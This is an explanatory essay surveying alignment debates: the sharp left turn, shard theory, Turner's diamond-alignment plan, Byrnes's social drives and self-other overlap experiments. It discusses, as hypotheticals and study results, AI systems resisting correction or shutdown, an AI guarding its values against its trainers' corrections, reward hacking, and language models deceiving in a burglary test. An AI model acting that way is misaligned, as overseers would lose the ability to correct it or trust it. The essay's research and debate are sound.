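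Now suppose Soares is wrong about niceness, and learning from human text has made the same AI care about its clients. Its concern may still be a set of separate responses to familiar situations. It wants the elderly man who writes to it to get his money, but has no settled view about people it will never hear from. If its abilities suddenly expanded, most of its important decisions would affect such people, and its concern for the man might not extend to them.

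The two arguments partly overlap because both assume that little pulls an AI's aims towards human ones, so evidence that human text does pull them that way would weaken both. They also overlap in what Soares later wrote about reflection, since an AI that has become much more capable is better able to examine and change its own values.

The June post, however, is mostly about control, which is different from kindness. Soares used Yudkowsky's test in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, and then do nothing else. One commenter suspected that an AI with good values would fail this test, because about 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them would not want to stand by. A sharp left turn could therefore destroy an AI's obedience and leave its kindness intact. Another commenter expected something like this, predicting that willingness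 to accept correction would generalise very badly, ordinary values moderately well, and ways of weighing values against each other very well.

### What would count as evidence

Soares knew that readers might call his claim unfalsifiable, so he listed in advance some findings that would not count against it. His main example was language models' success at answering moral questions, which he compared to chimpanzees following human cues more easily than squirrels do. If both animals were made intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, he argued, the chimpanzees would be no more likely than the squirrels to give up their hunger and eat purely for fitness.

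This is a reasonable way to treat evidence that both sides expect. Suppose Soares had thought it 90 percent likely that language models would learn to answer moral questions well, and an optimist 95 percent. The models' success would shift the odds in the optimist's favour by a factor of only about 1.06. Soares also made his prediction before the most impressive results arrived, so he was not inventing an excuse afterwards.

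He was vaguer about what would change his mind. One possibility was a technical understanding of how intelligence works. Another was AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he did not say which thresholds and only hoped he would recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him, but too late for him to work on something else.

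The claim is testable in principle, since it predicts an event that will either happen or not, but it gives little guidance before then. Without a list of thresholds, nobody can say whether an AI system has passed one that Soares had in mind.

Researchers could get earlier evidence from the two lessons at OpenMind. They could train a series of increasingly capable models to avoid wishful thinking and to accept shutdown, and test how well each habit holds up in unfamiliar situations. If both held up equally well through several large gains in ability, that should count against Soares's view. He could answer that none of the models was general enough yet, but that answer would become less convincing each time he gave it.

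### Early responses

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked Soares what he considered the biggest differences between building an AI and human evolution. Ngo argued that the two will be alike in some ways and different in others, that any solution to alignment will use at least one of the differences, and that the human example alone cannot show which proposals use them well. He also asked whether raising a child counts as a real example of developing an intelligence, since Soares had called evolution the only one.

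In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo had already suggested an important difference between human evolution and AI training. Chimpanzees evolved with almost no accumulated culture, so evolution did not select them for developing technology. Humans made enormous gains once they could pass on what they learned. AI systems can learn from human language and culture from the start of training, so Ngo did not expect culture to give later systems another large jump. This weakens Soares's July comparison with textbooks, though AI systems could still accumulate new discoveries of their own.

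Ngo also asked why an AI would not become very good at thinking accurately about science well before it became very good at pursuing goals consistently, for example by avoiding shutdown. He granted that each skill has a common structure. He had the impression that Yudkowsky considered the two structures basically the same, but he did not think that would settle the question. Someone before the industrial revolution might have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, so people who would soon control huge amounts of energy would soon be able to create huge amounts of matter. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same, but making a human-sized pile of matter takes far more energy than humans can generate.

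If AI systems become skilled at science before they start resisting correction, people might have a period in which those systems can do excellent research, including research on alignment. Soares argued that both the skill and the resistance follow from good thinking, but he did not estimate in his post how far apart they might appear, which leaves Ngo's question open.

Vika, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tried to make the argument more precise in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, which splits it into three main claims. The first is that an AI's abilities will generalise to many areas it was not trained in. The second is that alignment methods that used to work will fail during this change. The third is that humans will not be able to intervene, because the change happens too fast for them to notice or because they notice but cannot find a solution in time. The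 paper also lists two optional claims, that abilities in different areas will all generalise at once and that they will do so in a sudden jump.

They also suggested how a jump might happen. An AI could be improving steadily at many skills but be held back by the lack of one, such as an understanding of its own situation. Once it worked out that it was an AI, and how its developers trained and used it, it could plan with that knowledge and suddenly make much better use of its other skills. In another of their examples, an AI keeps notes for itself, and its store of knowledge grows until it reaches a critical point. Alignment methods might appear to work before that point and fail after it.

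The breakdown shows how much of Soares's argument someone can reject and still worry about AI risk. One of the four researchers later commented that a more widely shared account of the risk requires abilities to generalise far and humans to fail to intervene, but does not require a sudden jump. It probably also requires alignment methods to fail in some way, but not to be fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems.

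A commenter under Soares's post wrote that if capabilities grew gradually, developers could correct each alignment failure as it appeared, which would leave humanity in a much better position. But the commenter saw two remaining problems. At some level of capability, people could no longer tell whether an AI's output was good, so they could not correct it properly. And even if most developers increased capabilities slowly, a single reckless developer could make a sudden jump.

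## The shard theory reply: values are learned within one lifetime

Soares explains human kindness through natural selection among our ancestors, whereas shard theorists look at how a person's values develop from birth. They accept that evolution built the brain's reward system, but they think people learn most of their values, and that training an AI is broadly the same kind of learning. If they are right, anyone who wants to know whether training could make an AI care about people should study how people come to care about anything.

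LessWrong credits the series of posts that set out the theory to Charles Foster and Logan Smith as well as Turner and Pope. According to Udell's overview on LessWrong, the aim is to explain how a learner's reward schedule relates to the values it ends up with, whether the learner is a person or a machine.

### From a reflex to a considered value

Turner thinks of reward as something that changes the learner, rather than as the learner's goal. In his view, a reward strengthens whatever computations have just led to it, and an AI trained on customer ratings may or may not come to want high ratings. He expected capable AI systems to want reward somewhat, but less than the things they had learned to pursue before they understood their own training.

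Turner and Pope's example is a baby who likes juice. Sweet tastes trigger a built-in reward, which strengthens the movements that got the juice into her mouth. Soon, when she sees a juice pouch in front of her, she grabs it and drinks by reflex. One day the pouch is behind her, and she happens to turn around. Seeing it sets off the reflex, and the reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing.

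Her brain has meanwhile been learning to predict what she will see and hear, so she has a rough model of the room, including things out of sight. After enough repetitions, just thinking that the juice is behind her makes her turn. Later she can plan crudely by predicting which movements will bring a pouch into view and choosing among them.

By then other things attract her too, such as friendly adults. If she kept turning back and forth between the juice and an adult, she would get neither, and learning tends to remove such dithering. Turner and Pope describe the result as a kind of bidding, in which each shard makes some plans more likely and others less. They thought most shards pursue outcomes only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does, so the word "bidding" makes shards sound cleverer than they meant.

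Turner later pointed out, in his account of reflection, that someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby needs to know this about himself, or he will wrongly predict that he'll walk past the bag. Suppose the baby has grown up and knows that she drinks juice whenever it is in the fridge. She also cares about her teeth and about breakfast with her family, so she stops buying juice during the week and keeps it for Sunday mornings. Her juice drinking began as a reflex, but it is now a habit she has thought about and would defend.

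Shard theorists think caring about people develops in the same way. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, the strengthened thoughts become a general tendency to seek the friend's company. But the smile must already be rewarding. Turner and Pope accept that human brains have a range of built-in rewards, and Byrnes argued that kindness depends on very specific ones. An AI gets whatever rewards its developers choose. Shard theory therefore offers some hope that a suitable training scheme exists, but no reason to expect kindness from every scheme.

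### Why a child and not evolution

Pope puts evolution aside, arguing that it affected human values only by shaping how brains learn and what they find rewarding. Anyone who can study that learning directly gains little by also asking what natural selection favoured.

Turner's further reason was that human values are "inaccessible to the genome". A child forms her concept of a friend from experience, and her genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent it. So evolution could not write "care about your friends" into her brain, just as a programmer cannot write it into a neural network. Both can set up a learning process and some fairly simple rewards, and any concern for friends has to develop from those.

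Critics objected that twin studies show genes account for part of the variation in people's biases. Turner replied that mathematical skill is probably heritable too, but he doubted that the genome contains any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well particular regions of the brain learn. This answer is reasonable, but it also supports Soares's case. If small genetic differences in how brains learn can change what people value, the much larger differences between a brain and an artificial network could change values far more. Turner conceded that an AI would not share the brain's "inductive biases", its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. He guessed that shard theory would still apply and left the question to experiments.

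### A reviewer's answer to Soares

The most systematic reply to *Niceness is unnatural* came from a commenter who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts and broadly agreed with them. He accepted Soares's main claim that niceness will not appear by default, but not that it has no basin of attraction at all, though he doubted that Soares meant this.

He agreed completely with Soares that kindness is only one way to earn trust. He thought trying to recreate the selection pressures of human prehistory was doomed, because the process could turn out in many ways, nearly all of them ruinous. But he also thought it was unnecessary, because researchers could work out how human social instincts operate without repeating the evolutionary process that produced them.

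The reviewer answered the argument from details in the same way. He argued that the accidents of evolution are "screened off" by the actual design of human minds, which means that someone who knew the design would learn nothing more about kindness from how it evolved. Engineers could therefore reproduce human niceness without thinking about DNA, calories or the speed of neurons. He didn't want to copy everyday niceness anyway. He worried much more about getting an AI to care about other agents for their own sake at all, which he considered one of the hard parts.

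The point about history is correct, but it was less useful in 2022 than it sounds, because neuroscientists could observe kind people and scan their brains but could not say which circuits made them kind. Soares was also writing about what happens when developers just reward nice behaviour and hope the AI turns out nice, and the reviewer conceded that this would not be enough. Their real disagreement was over whether anyone could find the mechanism and build a version of it into an AI, which is close to the project Byrnes was already working on.

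The reviewer thought that if empathy depends on modelling other people with the same circuits one uses for oneself, AI developers will have to work within that design constraint. He expected them to end up with something similar anyway, because AI research seemed to be heading that way and reusing circuits is the kind of easy shortcut machine learning always takes. He did not expect others to share this view.

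He was least sure about reflection. He thought an AI would protect altruism it already endorsed, but agreed that getting altruism safely to that stage was probably not trivial. He pointed to a plan by Turner that listed this as an open problem.

### Training an AI to value diamonds

The plan concerned diamonds rather than people. The original problem, described in *diamond maximizer*, is to write a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if run on an impossibly large computer. Diamond has a precise physical definition, so researchers can study how to give an AI a goal without first deciding what a good future would be.

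Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, proposed an easier version of the problem in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. His AI has to make a lot of diamonds but may care about other things too. He wanted to show that "extremely boring" methods, mostly ordinary rewards and carefully chosen examples, might be enough. He made up many of the details and did not think this was the most likely way AGI would be built. The AI in his story kills everyone, but this does not count against the plan because its only aim is to get diamonds made.

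Training begins with prediction, which gives the AI a general picture of the world, including a concept of diamond. The AI then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Reinforcement learning then rewards the AI for approaching diamonds, at first by walking to one, and later by winning simulated chess games or solving real mazes that have a diamond at the end.

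Rewarding the AI for approaching a diamond might only teach it to approach shiny things. The trainers therefore swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the AI for approaching those. "Diamond" is one of the few concepts the AI already has that separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so Turner expected gradient descent to use it. He also thought the AI would not be deceiving its trainers at this early stage, because it doesn't yet know that it is in training and so cannot pretend to like diamonds to protect some other goal.

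Nobody has to define a diamond in this process. If the AI's choices depend on its own ordinary concept of a diamond, it will steer towards typical diamonds, much as people come to like diamonds without studying crystal structure.

The trainers also teach the AI to want more diamonds. They offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50 percent chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. As the tasks get harder, the AI picks up other shards, such as ones for winning games and for gaining power. But every task ends with a diamond, so each reward strengthens the diamond shard, and that shard comes to influence most of what the AI does.

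Eventually the AI understands its own training. It notices that further training might strengthen its interest in power and weaken its interest in diamonds, so it has its own alignment problem. Turner thought it could solve this more easily than humans can. It could inspect its own parameters, test a change on an isolated copy, and return to an earlier version if the copy began to care less about diamonds.

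The last step is what Turner calls a "values handshake" among the shards. For example, one shard might make the AI stop to look at nearby diamonds and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others far away. If the AI fetched the distant ones first, it would have more diamonds and could still look at the nearby ones later. The AI therefore revises its habits until they no longer conflict, and settles on a stable set of goals in which diamonds play a large part.

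### Soares's objections

Soares doubted that Turner's training would produce a general intelligence. He argued that lessons only about diamonds would produce a stupid robot that steers towards diamonds. Lessons that required real thinking would also reinforce goals that have little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

Turner answered that chess and difficult mazes do require thinking. He agreed that the AI would acquire other goals, and his plan had always allowed for them. He also guessed that reinforcement learning might help the AI surpass its human teachers by making better use of the skills it had copied from them, much as simple formulas often beat experts who know what to look at but weigh it badly.

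Soares also expected the AI to learn similar but wrong goals. It might come to care about glittering things, stones in fashionable cuts, or being close to diamonds rather than whether diamonds exist. Turner asked why it wouldn't care about diamonds as well. But he accepted that the diamond shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways he expected the plan to fail.

Wentworth made a more specific version of this objection. He thought most of the pieces of Turner's story were basically right but saw one fatal flaw, which was that people make systematic mistakes when they give rewards. If trainers often mistake a certain kind of glass for diamond, then "diamond or that kind of glass" predicts the rewards better than "diamond" does, and training should favour it. He gave a real example in which human raters rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand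 learned to hover in front of the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

Pope replied that learners rarely work out the hidden process behind their rewards. Even neuroscientists, who know about the brain's reward circuits, do not usually devote their lives to stimulating them. Wentworth pointed out that the AI would not need to understand the whole process, only the simple patterns in the errors. Pope expected the AI to end up with many overlapping shards, each with a slightly different idea of a diamond, so it might prefer cut and polished stones to a plain slab.

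Turner found this reassuring. With more values bargaining, one of them is more likely to be what the trainers wanted. He would much rather be certain of getting 10 percent of the reachable universe than have a 20 percent chance of getting all of it. Wentworth answered that many imperfect versions of a value might all fail in the same way. If every shard responds to how a stone looks, a very good imitation will satisfy all of them. Many shards help only if their errors differ, and errors that come from the same trainers probably won't differ much.

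Soares also complained that Turner had changed the problem. The point of the diamond problem was to learn how to aim a mind precisely at anything, and he thought the plan did little more than train an AI around diamonds and hope that some of its caring about them survived. Turner thought the precise version was a mistake, because a mind devoted to a single quantity is extremely hard to make and an unnatural goal. He offered no new technique and suggested that developers might not need one, just as "train a deep network" was good advice about computer vision even though it did not explain how the network would recognise a cat.

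### Would the value survive reflection?

Soares's most serious objection applied his argument about reflection to Turner's AI. Most people care about others too much to kill a hundred thousand of them one at a time, yet a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Reflection could resolve that inconsistency by making the person either unwilling to drop the bomb or willing to kill people one at a time. Soares saw nothing in Turner's essay to show that an AI would still value diamonds after reflecting.

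Turner replied with the example of an AI that mostly chooses whichever option it predicts will lead to more diamonds. If it considers adopting new goals that would produce none, it predicts that this would lead to fewer diamonds, so it does not adopt them.

This is a good argument, and it proves that reflection does not have to discard values at random, because an agent that reflects still uses its existing values to choose. Turner also had a plausible answer to Soares's example of the person who gives up sneering at a rival group. He argued that the person gives up this enjoyment because it conflicts with several other things they care about and endorse. Making diamonds would compete with an AI's other goals for energy and materials, but none of those goals is opposed to diamonds as such, so Turner expected the shards to trade. He still considered the general worry unresolved.

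However, the argument applies equally to a value that is close to the intended one but wrong. An AI that cares about glitter would reject changes that lead to less glitter, including corrections from trainers who had noticed the mistake. Turner's reply therefore shows that a strong value tends to last, but not that it is the right one. The AI has to learn the right value earlier in training, where Wentworth's objection applies.

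The value must also be active while the AI is deciding what to become, since an inactive shard has no influence. Suppose the system that helps an elderly man with his pension cares about him whenever he is typing to it. If it reconsiders its goals at night, when no client is present, its concern for him may have no effect on the result. It could neglect his interests without deciding against him, just because it was thinking about other things.

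Turner was aware of this. One of his five open questions was how to connect the diamond shard to the AI's picture of itself so that other shards could not remove it. Another was what happens to a goal such as being near diamonds when an AI that thought it was a robot discovers that it is a program spread across many servers. He thought only the other three would be fairly easy to study in weaker systems: whether the theory is broadly right, whether the concept forms as intended, and whether the shard does.

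Commenters disagreed about which shards would have the most influence. One expected it to be those closest to the AI's planning, such as an interest in science or power, because reflection starts in planning. The AI might then treat its safer habits as quirks to plan around rather than as things of fundamental value, which is how he treated his own urge to eat ice cream whenever he saw some. Another commenter thought reflection was a situation like any other, so trainers could have the AI reflect and reward it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That might help, but an AI that can think about its own training can also work out which conclusion its trainers want to hear, a problem that Turner's early lessons did not have.

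Finally, the AI has to foresee a change in its values. Most people who lose their faith after reading philosophy did not intend to lose it when they started reading. Turner's AI can guard against this by inspecting and restoring itself, but it gets those abilities late, and developers unsure of its goals would have good reason not to grant them.

The exchange suggests that whether an AI stays kind depends on what training produces before it starts to reflect. If the AI already cares strongly about people, and this affects how it thinks about itself, Soares's prediction that reflection will "shred" its kindness looks too pessimistic. If its kindness is weak or narrow, Turner's reply gives little reason to expect it to survive. In Turner's own story, the AI has a weak shard for human approval and still kills everyone, which is discouraging even though valuing approval is different from kindness.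 Turner expected plans for human values to be harder than the one for diamonds, but not fundamentally harder.

### The missing middle

Ngo criticised the theory itself. He thought much of what shard theorists said was close to what machine-learning researchers already assumed, namely that a network is a collection of rules of thumb. He was more interested in how such rules combine into something that pursues goals. For example, a person's separate habits of caring about others can grow into a strict utilitarian outlook, which then overrides some of those habits. In his view, shard theorists ignored this question because they were so determined to rebut the picture of an AI as a perfectly rational maximiser.

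Another critic described the problem as a hole in the middle of Turner's story. The story begins with shards that are rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and ends with shards that foresee threats to their influence and negotiate with each other. This seems to repeat, inside the AI, the old puzzle of how simple rules become a capable agent. Turner thought the hole was smaller, because the juice example already explains how a reflex turns into planning, but he agreed that a substantial gap remained.

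Shard theory had no worked-out account of what happens while a set of habits is turning into an agent that weighs its options by their consequences. Soares's disagreement with Turner is about that stage, but Turner's reply describes an agent that already weighs its options by their consequences for diamonds.

Another critic granted that value formation might be robust enough for most reasonable training schemes to work, but asked how anyone would find this out in advance. Turner replied that it could be true without anyone knowing it. The critic agreed, but thought that developers who did not understand the process would have to make many choices blindly, each of which would lower their chances of success.

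### What became of the programme

Turner later explained that he had become stuck and burned out before he got past the introductory material. Some readers told him that everyone already knew what he was saying, and he felt he was failing to communicate many of his intuitions. He also thought more theory was premature, because he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several shards for different situations. He turned to experiments and found some evidence for this in the maze-solving network.

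Others continued to test shard theory against research in psychology. A June 2024 post on LessWrong found that the theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, the kind of learning in which a dog comes to expect food at the sound of a bell. But the theory did not cover top-down influences in the brain, which may make people's learned values less tied to particular situations. If so, shard theory may exaggerate how fragmented human values are, and human kindness would be a less direct guide to an AI whose habits really are separate.

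By 2026, shard theory had not become the method Udell's overview described for predicting an AI's values from its schedule of rewards. Turner's plan still lists its five questions as open. Researchers now look for answers mainly in experiments on language models, and most of these researchers do not talk about shards.

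## The brain-like AGI reply: kindness needs built-in social drives

Shard theorists explained how rewards could build values, but they did not work out which rewards make a person care about other people. Byrnes made that question central to his research. In his view, humans are kind because evolution gave the brain's reward function social drives, such as one that makes a friend's happiness feel good. He thinks an AI without similar drives would learn a great deal about people without caring about them.

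Byrnes therefore agreed with Soares that kindness would not arise on its own. Soares expected failure because human kindness has odd origins, but Byrnes saw those origins as a reason to find out how the social drives work, since engineers might then be able to build something similar on purpose.

In a comment under *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes strongly agreed that developers should not look for kind AI systems by recreating evolution in a world that favors cooperation. He added that neither shard theory nor alignment by default depends on doing so. He was spending 80 percent of his time on the drives behind human social instincts. Understanding them would give researchers at least one worked example of how built-in drives and an upbringing together produce an adult's desires. Researchers might then learn to predict what an AI would want.

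He did not want to copy the human drives exactly, which he called "almost definitely a very bad plan". For all he knew, they work only in a learner with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. Engineers who understood the drives could adapt them or reach a similar result another way. He also agreed with Soares that things could go wrong when an AI reflects on its values.

The obstacle remained that nobody knew how the drives work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, Byrnes still thought only that a workable design probably exists.

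### What the drives do

Byrnes locates the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old structures. This function makes eating good when a person is hungry and makes pain bad. He thinks it also includes social drives. Mice have particular hormones and groups of cells in the hypothalamus that lead them to care for their young, and he sees no reason why humans should lack something similar.

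Byrnes describes one drive that makes another person's happiness rewarding in itself, and another that makes people want to impress those they like and admire. The second drive leads people to adopt their group's norms, almost whatever they are, and to take pride in following them. Byrnes remarks that if the people he respects think genocide is bad, he probably will too, and that the same would be true if they thought it was wonderful. An AI with only this second drive would therefore be about as kind as the people it admired.

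Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, proposed a less biological account of kindness in the comments on Byrnes's essay *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Barnett thought people mostly learn from experience that hurting others is against their own interests, and that they come to treat this lesson as a moral rule, so they don't drop it as soon as circumstances change.

Byrnes replied that people learn many useful habits without turning them into morals. Using a bookmark is usually a good idea, for example, but nobody feels guilty about not using one in a fragile book. He thought people moralise a habit only when it affects what others will think of them, and that this requires a special drive. Barnett answered that he had never meant that people moralise every useful habit. He suggested that they moralise what others teach them to see in moral terms, especially rules that earn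 trust, and said this was consistent with the drive to follow norms that Byrnes proposed. The bookmark example shows that people need something besides usefulness to moralise a habit, but it does not show how much of that is innate.

Like Soares, Byrnes thinks AI systems could cooperate without caring about each other. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, he pointed out that companies do not care about each other's profits but work together all the time, using contracts, escrow accounts and audited books. He also knew a sociopath who had become head of research at a major university, and he considered such careers close to proof that a mind can be very competent without compassion.

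Byrnes concluded that an AI will not be kind if nothing in its code or training process favours kindness for its own sake. It would cooperate with people while that served its interests and betray them when it no longer did. This is hard to dispute, because the AI would otherwise have to become kind by coincidence or reason its way into kindness from nothing. But Byrnes called the condition "a very big 'if'" and opposed using the claim as a general proof of doom, because something in the training process might favour kindness. For example, empathy might follow automatically from the way a learner represents other people.

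### Does empathy come free?

Millidge argued in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that empathy arises naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward. A brain must judge situations it has never experienced, so it learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the brain's internal representation of a situation. Similar situations have similar representations, and "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" share the concept of pain. A reward model that has learned to treat one's own pain as bad will therefore treat another person's pain as somewhat bad too, even if the underlying reward function is purely selfish.

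Millidge thought a learner could avoid this only by keeping two copies of every concept, one for itself and one for others, which would take at least twice the storage and data. He expected empathy to be strongest between similar creatures, and he noted that people feel more for their own group and for closely related species. He also expected empathy to be common among mammals. Rats, for example, will not pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock.

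If Millidge is right, an AI that learns from human text might represent human suffering in much the same way as its own states, and care about it to some degree without anyone planning this. He warned that an AI that runs in a data centre, has no human body and can copy itself might be too different from people for this to happen.

Byrnes answered with an analogy. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu might be pleased when she first sees feta. The resemblance stops mattering once she takes a bite, and no sensible adult likes feta because it looks like tofu. Byrnes argued that "I am eating tofu" and "Ahmed is eating tofu" are as easy to tell apart as tofu and feta, and that the brain has just as much reason to value them differently, because when Ahmed eats, nobody else tastes the food or becomes less hungry.

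To see how the correction works, suppose that eating tofu gives a hungry child 10 units of reward. Her reward model has assigned 5 units to the feature "someone is eating tofu" and 5 to the feature "I am the one eating." When she watches Ahmed eat tofu, the model predicts 5 units, but she receives none. The prediction error is the reward she receives minus the predicted reward, or −5. In this example, each error changes the value of every feature present by half the error.

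| Who eats | Predicted reward | Reward received | Prediction error | New value of "someone is eating tofu" | New value of "I am the one eating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 5 | 0 | −5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| The child | 7.5 | 10 | +2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Ahmed | 3.75 | 0 | −3.75 | 1.88 | 6.25 |
| The child | 8.12 | 10 | +1.88 | 2.81 | 7.19 |

Each round reduces the predicted reward from Ahmed's meal by a quarter, from 5 to 3.75 and then to 2.81. After ten rounds it is below 0.3. The predicted reward from the child's own meal returns to 10 every time she eats. She ends up liking to eat tofu but hardly caring whether Ahmed gets any.

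Byrnes had raised the same problem in a 2023 comment on Millidge's post, using chocolate as an example. Since adults have empathy, he thought something must prevent this correction. His preferred explanation was that the brain can detect when a thought is a simulation of someone else's experience, and might then withhold the error signal or use the information for something else.

Another commenter asked whether empathy about chocolate survives, since adults don't usually imagine the taste when they see someone eating it. Byrnes offered a better example: seeing someone get punched in the stomach still made him cringe. He said he might stop cringing if he saw it every day, but he suspected this would mostly be because he had learned to pay attention to something else.

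Millidge replied that people often do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure. He suggested that where empathy persists, the brain passes the signal to another region, which determines whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then supplies real reward or punishment. A friend's good luck or an enemy's bad luck would then feel good.

This reply abandons much of the claim that empathy arises without a dedicated mechanism. The overlap between self and other may still be the raw material, but a further mechanism makes it last and determines who benefits. Byrnes asked what that mechanism is, how it tells friends from enemies, and what turns the raw signal into the full range of social emotions. He later called Millidge's answer "a bit vague". Byrnes did accept that the overlap exists and is probably part of the real mechanism.

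The rats' behavior does not settle the matter, because an evolved drive could also stop a rat from pulling the lever. A brain-imaging study that Millidge cited is more useful. In it, Israeli and Palestinian teenagers at first responded with empathy to people on both sides of the conflict, then suppressed the response to the other side. By adolescence they had often seen other people in pain without feeling that pain in their own bodies. If their empathy were only a prediction mistake, it should have disappeared long before. The study therefore fits Byrnes's view that something protects it.

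One commenter suggested that ordinary childhood might supply the missing rewards, because a young child does better when the people around her are well and happy. Byrnes doubted that the lesson would last. He noted that driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought once he was old enough. He also pointed out that adolescents are notorious for ignoring their parents' well-being while they still depend on it.

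Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, proposed a related view called the preference fulfillment hypothesis. He suggested that people predict what others want by simulating them, and that an additional motivation makes people value the outcomes the simulated person would prefer. On this account, simulation does not produce the motivation by itself, but simulation is probably the more complicated part, and language models may already be able to do it. A little reinforcement learning might then be enough to add the motivation.

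A commenter objected that a powerful AI could fulfil people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy, and that an AI serving only people's current preferences might stop them from ever changing their minds. Sotala agreed that neither would be true niceness. He had no strong reason to expect it to appear automatically, but he hoped people could train for it deliberately.

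The tofu argument is weaker for language models because it requires a learner whose own rewards separate its welfare from everyone else's. A model in pretraining never gets hungry, so nothing teaches it that only its own meals matter. Reinforcement learning could teach something similar later if concern for others lowered the model's reward. One of Millidge's readers expected gradient descent to leave a harmless flinch alone but remove any empathy that changed an agent's plans. Millidge largely agreed, and said the result would depend on the reward function and the training data.

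### Training models to represent others like themselves

Developers could also create the overlap deliberately. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried this with three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who they were about. In one prompt, the model has the goal of stealing an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob has that goal and the model must suggest a room to him. They recorded the activity at one layer for each prompt and used gradient descent to reduce the average squared difference between the two recordings. They did not reward the models for honest answers.

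They then tested the models on a story about a burglary. The model is in a house with Bob, and only the model knows which of two rooms contains an expensive object and which contains a cheap one. Both want to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where it is, and the researchers counted the answer as deceptive if the model directed him to the cheap one. They trained each model five times and tested each version on 250 examples, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training.

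| Model | Deceptive answers before training | With an instruction to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

All fifteen training runs together took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor. In a different story about a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100 percent to zero in the two larger models but hardly changed in the smallest. The larger models lost a little general ability, with scores on a standard conversation test falling from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5. All three models could still tell their own knowledge from Bob's in nearly every case, so the training had not simply merged the two characters.

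The exact figures depend on the set-up. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 percent for the same Mistral model. In Gemma, the researchers' usual measure of overlap across the network did not change, and they found an increase only when they measured a different set of layers. The change in behaviour was large, but it is less clear for Gemma that greater overlap caused it.

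Even if overlap did cause the honesty, this would not show that the models cared about Bob. A model that would send itself to the room with the expensive object may have learned to send Bob there too. In the burglary story, Bob and the model always want the same thing, so this habit looks the same as helping him. Researchers could separate the two by having Bob want the cheap object. A model that cared what Bob wanted would then send him to the cheap object, while a model that treated him as a copy of itself would still name the expensive one. A commenter on the project made the same point, saying that if a person wants coffee, the AI should get it for that person and not for itself.

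Honesty and kindness also don't always go together. The story gives the model a goal, and the trained model gives that goal away to Bob, a burglar. This could show concern for Bob, but the model might also have become worse at following the story. A model that cared about Bob would have to act on that concern without being asked, for example by warning him about a loose stair.

Byrnes welcomed research on overlap but told Carauleanu that his hopes for it were too simple, because an AI that suffers when people suffer might make them happier or might painlessly kill them. Byrnes also expected the overlap to disappear with enough training, for the reason he had given Millidge. Carauleanu answered that other incentives might outweigh the pressure to remove it, and that a brain might leave a small error uncorrected when little is at stake. He was fairly uncertain about this, and Byrnes still thought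 the human brain has a special mechanism.

Carauleanu and colleagues also tested overlap training on a small simulated agent that knew where a goal was and was followed around by a second agent. The first agent earned extra reward for luring the follower towards a false goal. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent with no reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded. But the researchers applied the overlap training alongside that reward. A harder test would be to stop the overlap training, keep rewarding deception, and measure how long the honesty lasted.

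Others have looked inside language models for something closer to empathy or emotion. Juan Cadile searched for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to acting with empathy. He could detect them very well but had less success using them to change behaviour. One model stayed coherent when he pushed it towards or away from empathy, while another became more empathetic when he added the direction but became incoherent when he removed it. He could learn almost nothing about one model from the directions in another.

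Researchers have also derived 171 "emotion vectors" from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about particular human emotions. Such a vector shows that the network represents something that accompanies fear or joy in a story. But a novelist also needs to represent a villain's joy, and a sociopath can understand a victim's fear very well. In Byrnes's terms, these findings are about knowledge of feelings, but what matters is whether the network gives another person's feelings any weight in its decisions.

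### Kindness borrowed from human text

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes accepted that current language models mostly seem nice, even though nobody has given them the social drives that kindness depends on in his theory. He attributed their niceness to imitation and found it implausible that it was only a front for scheming.

In pretraining, a model learns to produce the kind of text it observes, which Byrnes calls a "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. He thinks nothing similar happens in a brain. For a person, hearing a word and saying it involve different signals, and people imitate others only because they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, but avoid it if a person they despise does. A language model needs no such desire to continue text as a human would. Kind people in human writing are not usually plotting a betrayal,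 so most of the kindness a model copies from them is lasting.

If a learner with no social drives and no such imitation saw Ahmed queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, and it might work out what Ahmed wants. It could use this information in its own plans, but the information would give it no reason to want Ahmed to be happy.

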